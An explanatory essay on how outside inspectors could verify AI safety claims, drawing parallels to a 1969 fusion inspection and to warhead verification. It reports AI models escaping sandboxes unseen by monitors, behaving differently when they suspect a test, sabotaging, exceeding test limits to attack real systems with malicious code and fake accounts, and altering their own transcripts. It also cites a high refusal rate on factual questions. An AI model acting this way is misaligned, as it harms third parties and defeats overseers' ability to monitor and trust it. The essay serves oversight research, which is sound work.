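- AISI had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.
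- In a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs.

The sandbox figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. AISI also tested a version with its safeguards switched off, which is not quite the system customers would get.

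The 96 per cent figure counts runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in a test, whether or not it concluded that it was. The figure doesn't show that this made the model behave any better. It comes from one model in one test, and a more realistic test might have produced a lower figure. It also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary work, because if the model considers the possibility in 96 per cent of its real tasks too, the test conditions match real use better than the figure suggests.

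If inspectors cannot rule out that a model behaves differently when it considers that it may be being tested, they should rely only on trials in which it did not consider this. Suppose that a model produces no failures in 10,000 trials but considers the possibility of a test in 96 per cent of them. The remaining 400 trials put an upper limit of 0.75 per cent on the failure rate, which would allow 7.5 million failures in a billion uses. Even this limit assumes that the 400 trials are a fair sample of ordinary use.

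A model that believes it is being tested can behave better or worse than it would in real use. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened when models mistook real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. cheema complains that Anthropic has published almost nothing about how much, or in which direction, awareness of a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

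Without that information, a good result could reflect either better training or better recognition of simulations. In Anthropic's simulations of dangerous situations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30 per cent, eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Either explanation could account for that fall, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about which one explains the better behaviour of newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic itself warned that its simulations do not predict behaviour in the real world.

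### Looking inside the model

Testers with black-box access see only a model's inputs and outputs, including any written reasoning. Those with white-box access can also examine the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Certain activation patterns tend to accompany certain subjects, so researchers can build tools that look for a pattern associated with being tested, or that translate activations into words.

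This matters because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 found that awareness of evaluation was significant and "not always verbalized". The same analysis indicated that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it recognised that they were transgressive. A tester who read only the output could easily have attributed such actions to a misunderstanding.

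Anthropic tried to find out how often Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affected what it did. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models.

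The 43 per cent does not contradict AISI's 96 per cent, because the tests were different and a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. The 43 per cent is more worrying in one respect, because it concerns what the model chose to do. But some of those choices may be harmless, such as adding a remark that the scenario looks artificial, and the score doesn't distinguish them from decisions to follow a rule the model would otherwise have broken.

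Inspectors with white-box access could try to measure the effect by weakening the internal pattern that accompanies recognition of a test, repeating the same trials and checking whether failures became more common. They would have to interpret the result carefully, because interfering with a model's activations may change its behaviour in ways unrelated to tests, much as Gottlieb's wire would have disturbed the plasma in T-3.

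According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work internally. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text work well enough that Anthropic is building monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change by December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

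The British tested their laser method on ZETA to show that it worked. Researchers can similarly test a tool for reading activations by training a fault into a model and giving the model to colleagues who don't know what the fault is. If the colleagues find the fault with the tool and miss it without the tool, the tool works on faults of that kind. A fault that arose by accident in ordinary training might be harder to find, and nobody would have a known answer to check the findings against.

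White-box access would therefore strengthen an inspection, but it would not let inspectors measure a model's safety. An alarming reading is a good reason to investigate, but a clean one is much weaker evidence because the tool may not recognise the pattern that matters.

### What outside testers have found

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results that August. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's released models through the usual programming interface, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made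 more mistakes.

A rival's tests are valuable because the developer has not spent months improving its model's performance on them. The results also illustrate the lack of a common scale. A model that refuses most questions looks careful if the tester counts false statements but useless if the tester counts answers, and no physical law determines how to weigh the two counts.

Governments also test models. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. In one pre-release study, it tested several Claude models for sabotage and reported that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also much more likely to produce output that did not match its written reasoning. The later Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. AISI warned that evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios limited its conclusions. A comparison of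 models on the same test is somewhat easier to interpret than a single rate, but only if the models are about equally good at recognising the test.

AISI made its most important finding by accident. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

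Nine failures in 43 runs give only a rough estimate of how often this happens, and the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 per cent. But they are enough to reject the claim that the model would stay within the limits of such an exercise.

Someone could object that the model thought the people were simulated. To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, since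 a model that convinces itself that real people are simulated is dangerous even if it would not harm them knowing they were real.

The incident also showed that making the tests more realistic can make them less safe. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests, and by 1 October it had tightened access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A more tightly sealed test is less likely to hurt anyone, but it is also less like real use and may be easier for a model to recognise, a problem the Culham team did not have with T-3.

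Government testers also depend on the company's cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

The visit most like the one to Moscow was to OpenAI. In July 2026 some of the company's AI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done. According to the summary in Henry (2026), *Unread, Not Unreadable*, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and from messages the agents had exchanged. METR found that the agents had altered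 parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

The investigators visited the laboratory but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it either. Nobody seems to have examined the model's activations during the incident or afterwards. The investigators could only audit the laboratory's records, much as if the British had reached Moscow after the Soviet crew had taken T-3 apart.

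### Checking the company's argument

Since no test can establish that a model is safe, companies defend their claims with longer arguments, which outsiders can also check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its case on misaligned behaviour into eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the known faults would do little harm, and that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe. An inspector can look for the weakest claim instead of judging whether the model is "safe" overall.

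The report concludes, for example, that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects their behaviour everywhere. Four arguments support this conclusion, but each on its own justifies rating such a fault only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models and another on tests of the current ones. Together they can justify the stronger conclusion only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Two checks that each miss a fault one time in five would both miss it one time in 25 if they were independent, but one time in five if they had the same blind spot. Evaluation awareness could be such a blind spot, because it might have misled testers of both the earlier and the current models. The company lists as a limitation of its case that it may have underestimated evaluation awareness, and an outside reviewer could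 ask how much of the conclusion would still hold if it has.

METR has carried out reviews of this sort. In October 2025 it published one of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage. It agreed with the company that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Identifying such disagreements can be useful even when the conclusion stands, because the company will probably reuse the argument for its next model, which may be harder to defend.

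However, it is easy to overstate what an outside check covers. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 includes a summary by METR (2026), but METR assessed how much the model could speed up AI research, not whether it was safe. METR used the model through its programming interface and was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, produced by a Norwegian centre, is narrower still. It compares Anthropic's published safety documentation with earlier examples and with documentation from OpenAI and Google to judge how open and verifiable it is, without testing the models.

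Preparing for outside scrutiny can also uncover facts that the company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

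Such discoveries have changed at least one safety claim. Anthropic had rated the overall alignment risk from Mythos Preview as "very low". By the release of Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

It is unclear how much evidence would change the rating again. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with "low" for Mythos 5.2, but he complains that the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides on these ratings by feel. The 25 specialists AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) were divided on whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. AISI concluded that existing oversight methods still work mostly well on today's systems, but that their foundations are likely to erode.

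In Moscow both sides knew beforehand that a reading of 100 eV in T-3's hottest plasmas would have disproved Artsimovich's claim. Before they begin, inspectors could similarly ask an AI company to list in writing the results that would make it change its rating or hold back the model.

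## How could inspectors see enough without taking secrets?

The Soviet physicists lost nothing by letting the British take T-3's temperature measurements home from Moscow. Magnetic fusion research had been open since 1958, nobody had a product to protect, and the temperatures alone were not enough for Britain to build its own T-3. A visitor to an AI laboratory, however, could leave with a copy of the model. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, and the copy works as well as the original. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) cites training costs of tens of millions of dollars as a reason for strictly controlling access to the weights, and Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million. A training method is even easier to take, because a visitor can remember it.

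Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a model that has trained on them will probably get a higher score. The British team did not have this problem, since T-3's plasma could not get hotter just because the Soviet crew had seen the laser. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. Inspectors who send their questions through a company's ordinary interface have to trust the company not to keep the questions.

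### What each level of access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting auditors do more than question a model. Rare failures are hard to find by asking questions. With the model's weights, auditors can calculate which small changes to a question would push the model towards a bad answer, study the mechanism behind a fault, or train the model a little further to see whether a dormant ability appears. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to the company's code, documentation, data and internal test results.

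*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit. Such testing works on any kind of model, carries less risk for the company, and is supposed to show accurately how the system would behave in practice. That last advantage has shrunk because models now often recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), a British group that tests models for deception, cites this as a reason for white-box access.

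| Access | What the inspectors get | Claims they can test | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that customers use | A released model's scores and ordinary behaviour | Unreleased models, and how the company made this one |
| Extended interface | Several checkpoints, written reasoning, and the option to switch safeguards off | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Whether the model hides abilities |
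| Weights and activations | The model's internal numbers, and permission to train it further | Whether recognising a test changes its behaviour | What the company trained it on, and how staff use it |
| Logs and data | Training data, job records and accounts of computing | How the company trained the model, and at what cost | Anything missing from the records |
| Staff and messages | Interviews, decision records and internal discussions | Whether the company follows its own safety rules | What the model will do |

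The timing of inspectors' access matters as well as its depth. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outsiders often get little access, information or time. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

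### A supervised room

The simplest way to protect the weights is to leave them where they are and bring the inspectors to them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, borrow the idea of a "clean room" from company mergers, in which a few people examine a rival's confidential papers but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. For an AI laboratory, the procedure could go like this:

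1. The two sides agree in writing what the inspectors may examine, what they may publish and who settles disputes.
2. The company gives them monitored computers in a secure room on its premises.
3. The inspectors run tests, read records and interview staff. No weights or files leave the room.
4. The company checks the draft report for secrets but cannot change its conclusions.
5. The inspectors publish the report, including a list of what they could not see.

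Companies have begun to try this. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR "employee-like access" and agreed that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. In November OpenAI signed up four groups (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) under terms that include a secure on-site environment and a procedure for disputes, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

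The OpenAI projects are fairly narrow. Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's own tests for faults such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's access as "scoped", though OpenAI has agreed that the team can publicly explain the limits of its work.

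Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four groups but thinks the pilot falls short of the promise. The complaint is serious because inspectors in a supervised room see only what the company has agreed to bring into it. Apollo's right to describe its limits doesn't widen its access, but it lets readers work out which claims nobody checked. More than 100 people called for this kind of openness everywhere, along with full editorial control for the evaluators, by signing AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

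An inspection room can also leak secrets in both directions. An inspector who learns a valuable training method cannot unlearn it, and may later want a job at a rival company. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods between such jobs, but the field has few experts, and long waits would reduce the number of auditors. The company, in turn, can record whatever the inspectors type on its computers, including their secret test questions.

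### The warhead inspector's box

Arms controllers have worked on a harder version of this problem for decades. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead can measure the radiation it gives off, but the measurements would also reveal how the warhead is built. The usual answer is an information barrier, which Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, describes as technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the inspectors while giving them an accurate check. In a simple version, a detector and a small computer sit inside a sealed box. The computer compares the radiation with agreed limits, and the box shows a green light if the object passes and a red one if it doesn't.

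Both sides have to trust the box, but whichever side builds it could rig it. The host could hide a switch that turns on the green light for an empty container, and the inspectors could hide a memory chip that stores the radiation readings. The inspectors must therefore convince themselves that the harmless output truly reflects the secret input, which *Information barriers and authentication* calls the "authentication problem". They cannot check this by taking the box apart after the measurement, because by then it may contain the host's secrets.

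Choosing equipment at random helps inspectors guard against tampering. Suppose the host builds ten identical boxes, and the inspectors pick one to use on the warhead and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigs one box, there is only a one in ten chance that the inspectors will use it on the warhead, and a nine in ten chance that they will take it apart. This still fails if the inspectors don't recognise the tampering. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* explores another remedy, supplying the hardware and its built-in software separately.

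### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a computer chip that does the job of the sealed box. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages that anyone can check against the manufacturer's published certificates. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory, so the computer's owner can't read it. It also signs a hash of the software it is running, so people can confirm remotely what will happen to their data before they send it.

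Trask and colleagues describe how a company and an outside tester can use one:

1. Either side rents a computer with an enclave and starts the agreed software. The only special power this gives it is to switch the computer off.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compares it with the hash it expects. The request includes a new random number, so that nobody can answer it with an old signature.
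3. If necessary, each side uploads a fake version of its material, such as invented questions in the right format, so that the other can write code that will fit the real thing.
4. The company sends in its encrypted weights and the testers send in their encrypted questions.
5. Each side examines the other's code, and the enclave runs it only after both have approved.
6. The enclave sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it, then shuts down.

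The fifth step is awkward because the code for running a model can also be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let the company black out parts of it. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and no approved operation can send data out of the enclave.

The first trial, in 2024, involved Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined, the non-profit group that wrote the software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of public biology data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call.

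The second trial protected real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, an American institute that studies AI auditing, asked the model unpublished questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and scored the answers itself. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set on harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see Google's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's answers.

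Trask and colleagues say the encryption takes less than 5 per cent of the computing, a figure they got from Nvidia and did not measure in the trial. The trial's weakness was that testers had to trust Google in several places. An enclave keeps its contents secret as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Google's own service also checked the enclave's signature. Part of the code for running Gemini was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect everything. Nothing suggests that Google looked inside the enclave, but testers who already distrusted it would have faced the authentication problem again.

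Model size is another limit, because the largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of traffic between enclaves could reveal details of the model. The company might also put a well-behaved model into the enclave and sell a different one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the enclave publish a hash of the weights with the test result, and that customers later receive signed answers from a model with the same hash. This would require the company to run its product inside enclaves too.

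Enclaves could also support tests beyond questions and answers. Inspectors could send in a program that reads the model's activations and reports one number, without seeing the activations. The same approach works for records. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a trial in which an outside evaluator practised on mock data, then searched a developer's private training data for harmful material. In each case the company has to make sure the approved program doesn't send out too much, since a program that printed every activation could reveal a great deal about the weights.

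### A zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes a version for warheads that doesn't need a secret computer in a box. Robert Goldston, one of its inventors, once directed the Princeton fusion laboratory, whose physicists had earlier doubted the T-3 results.

The inspectors already have a reference warhead that they believe is real. Detectors are placed behind it and behind the warhead under test, and the host secretly loads them with the opposite of the expected pattern of counts. The host then shines neutrons through both warheads, and each detector adds the neutrons that get through to its loaded count. Suppose a real warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector. The host loads that detector with 7,000 counts, so the total comes to 10,000, which reveals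 nothing about the design. If a fake lets 5,000 through, the total is 12,000 and the inspectors see a difference.

The host might try to hide the fake by loading 5,000 counts instead of 7,000. To prevent this, the inspectors wait until the last moment and then choose at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead. A host who has prepared one set for the fake has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round, and about a 97 per cent chance of being caught at least once in five rounds.

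For an AI model, the company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which works like the hashes used in replay. The inspectors then send a question, and the company returns the model's answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The inspectors check the proof without seeing the weights.

The check can be much cheaper than the original computation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose the company claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes *n*³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

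A(Br) = Cr

This check takes about 3*n*² steps. When *n* is 10,000, that is 300 million steps instead of a trillion, and a wrong *C* would almost never pass. Modern proof systems extend this kind of random check to a whole model and add random numbers to hide the secret ones.

Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion weights and found that a proof took 388 seconds to make and about 2.4 seconds to check. The same paper offers a much faster method that checks only one path through the network, but this reveals some of the model's weights and activations, which the company wanted to keep secret.

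Proof times have fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by the time they need per weight per token, measured in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds on a model with 13 billion weights. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a model with 32 billion, partly thanks to a faster chip, but it does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, also from 2026, hides them and takes 0.56 picoseconds on a much larger model, counting only the weights that the model uses for each token.

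At FlashProve's rate, a proof for 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time would take 56 seconds on one chip, compared with about 50 minutes for zkLLM. Proving ten thousand trials of that length would therefore take one chip less than a week. But AISI's simulated attack on a company network allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and proving a single attempt of that length at the same rate would take one chip about 65 days. The actual time would be longer, because each token takes longer to prove as the text grows.

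Proofs of *training* are much further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion weights. For the largest, committing to the weights took roughly half an hour, and proving a challenge of 512 tokens took another 131 seconds. At that rate, proving all 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3 would take about 120,000 years, so inspectors could check only a tiny sample this way.

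Unlike an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof of this kind does not hide the inspectors' questions from the company, which has to read each question to run the model on it and prove the answer. The method is therefore better suited to disputes about which model produced a published result than to secret safety tests. For instance, it might have settled the argument over Reflection 70B's private service if the company had committed to the model's weights beforehand.

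### Four levels of assurance

An audit may combine several of these arrangements, and readers of its report need to know how much the audit relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Their cost estimates are very rough, and their dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it could still miss | When feasible |
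|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Extended interface and some documents | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, sample logs and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights, data, logs and relevant staff | Compromised monitoring equipment | Perhaps early 2027 |
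| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend the first level for all leading AI systems and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for groups that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the proposal.

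The main objection to the first level is that a company could pass by describing its practices well, because the auditors largely accept what it tells them. A phrase such as "we found no evidence" can also suggest more assurance than three weeks with an interface can justify. At the second level, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but they assume that the parts they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. These assumptions are reasonable for a careless company but not for a dishonest one.

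The third level requires a company to open nearly everything to outsiders for years, the exposure that enclaves and clean rooms are meant to limit. The budget also looks too small for some of the work. Replaying 59 segments of Grok 4's training would cost about $29 million, several times the annual estimate, so the auditors would have to replay far less or find cheaper checks. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would still not rely on this level when the stakes were very high.

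The fourth level is meant for that sceptic, and it would include taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues consider this level infeasible today. Between rival states, the chips would raise the same difficulty as the warhead inspector's box, since a Chinese inspector and an American company might each distrust an enclave designed in the other's country.

On this scale the Culham team reached roughly the second level, since it made its own measurement but took some Soviet readings on trust. That was enough to establish an electron temperature, which the hosts could hardly have faked. A company can fake its training records much more easily, so the same access would justify less confidence. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading American AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors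 by 31 December 2026. How much those audits can establish will depend on the level they reach.

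## Why would a company or a state let inspectors in?

In 1969 each side wanted something that only the other could supply. Many Western physicists didn't believe Artsimovich's plasma was as hot as he reported, and Culham had a laser method that could measure its temperature. Culham needed a very hot plasma to show what the method could do. The British would gain from any clear reading, and the Soviet physicists expected a high one, so both sides could agree to the visit out of self-interest.

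An AI company usually has less to gain from letting inspectors in. Customers find out what a released model can do by using it, so the company rarely needs a visitor to vouch for the model's abilities. It does need outsiders to vouch for the model's safety, but a safety inspection could easily go badly for the company.

### When an invitation pays

Suppose a company thinks it will pass an inspection with probability *p*. Passing brings a benefit *B*, failing costs *L*, and the visit itself costs *C*. On average, the company gains from inviting inspectors if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L* + *C*, which means

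p > (L + C) / (B + L)

In a made-up example, passing an inspection is worth $10 million to a company, failing costs it $50 million and the visit costs $2 million. The company should invite inspectors only if it is at least 87 per cent sure of passing. Whenever failure costs much more than success earns, only companies that are nearly certain of passing will volunteer, and nobody will inspect the doubtful models, where an inspection would be most useful. Artsimovich was a natural volunteer because he was confident and had much to gain from being believed.

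Refusing can also cost the company an amount *R*, if the public becomes suspicious or a regulator imposes a fine. The company then does better to admit inspectors if *p* > (L + C − R)/(B + L). If *R* is $30 million, the threshold in the example falls to 37 per cent. If *R* is above $52 million, even a company that is sure to fail the inspection does better to admit them.

Companies might let inspectors in just to avoid suspicion. If the companies with the safest models invite inspectors, people will think worse of those that don't, which gives the next safest a reason to follow, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. The process stops working if the public can't tell a thorough inspection from a superficial one, because a company with doubts about its model can choose the superficial kind.

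A company may also want inspectors to find faults so that it can fix them. Even preparing for outside review can reveal faults. Anthropic discovered a fourth case of Claude breaking into real systems while it was preparing transcripts for METR. A company looking for faults might welcome an inspection it expected to fail, provided that it could keep the result private, but then the public would learn nothing from the inspection.

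### Customers, insurers and rivals

A business that buys a coding agent will pay for some assurance that the agent won't delete its files. But the agents that escaped from OpenAI's hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which was not a customer in that test, and buyers have little reason to pay to protect strangers. A liability law would give the developer a reason to do so. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft American bill, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

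Liability would give insurers a reason to want inspections. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and puts the chance of a full claim at 1 per cent a year. Its expected payout is $10 million a year. If an inspection convinced the insurer that the chance was 0.1 per cent, the expected payout would fall to $1 million, and it could cut the annual premium by up to $9 million. Brundage and colleagues' moderate audit starts at about $1 million, so the developer could save up to about $8 million in the first year after paying for the audit.

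It is difficult to turn an inspection's findings into a figure such as 0.1 per cent. AI insurers have few past claims to work from, whereas car insurers have millions of past accidents. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, speakers suggested learning from aerospace quality standards and the American star ratings for car safety, but they agreed that current tests of AI are narrow and soon out of date. An insurer also has no financial interest in damage beyond its policy limit, which the worst disasters would exceed.

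Rivals have a different reason to inspect one another. A company that spends an extra three months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. It might accept the delay if it could confirm that its competitors were also taking the time, but it would have to admit their inspectors in return. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the most outspoken people calling for slower AI development. Without inspections, a company that kept to a voluntary slowdown would be at a disadvantage to any that broke it. Even with inspections, an agreement between competitors to hold back products might break competition law unless a government approved it.

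### Choosing the inspector

| Inspector | Skill | Independence | Who pays | Freedom to publish bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory | Very high | Gains if the host looks bad | The rival | High, unless the two have agreed otherwise, but readers may discount it |
| Paid auditor | Varies; strongest on records and controls | Weak if the host can replace it | The host | Whatever the contract or the law allows |
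| Non-profit body | High, but in small teams | Needs the host's goodwill to get access | Donors, or sometimes the host | Depends on the access agreement |
| Government institute | High if it can recruit from the industry | Doesn't need the host's money, but answers to ministers | Taxpayers | Secrecy rules and diplomacy may limit it |
| International team | Hard to assemble | Members from opposing states can watch each other | Member states | May need those states' consent |

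Culham's staff had the expertise of a rival laboratory, but the British state paid them and they could publish in *Nature*. The nearest equivalent among AI inspectors is a government body such as Britain's AISI. tomsmilton writes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that AISI recruited technical staff from American AI developers for a "tour of duty" and was the only non-American government organisation to receive Mythos for safety testing.

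Recruiting from the industry makes an institute skilled, but it also makes its independence harder to protect. An inspector who hopes to return to a laboratory in two years has a reason not to offend it, and so does an institute whose access depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, so AISI knows that a company can withdraw access. Nothing suggests that AISI has softened a finding to keep its access, and its reports on Mythos 5 were unflattering, but a legal right of access would remove the temptation.

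A company that pays its auditor could be buying a favourable report. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that laboratories could pay these evaluators as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". That condition rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year.

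Auditors' reports can depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the factories cut their pollution.

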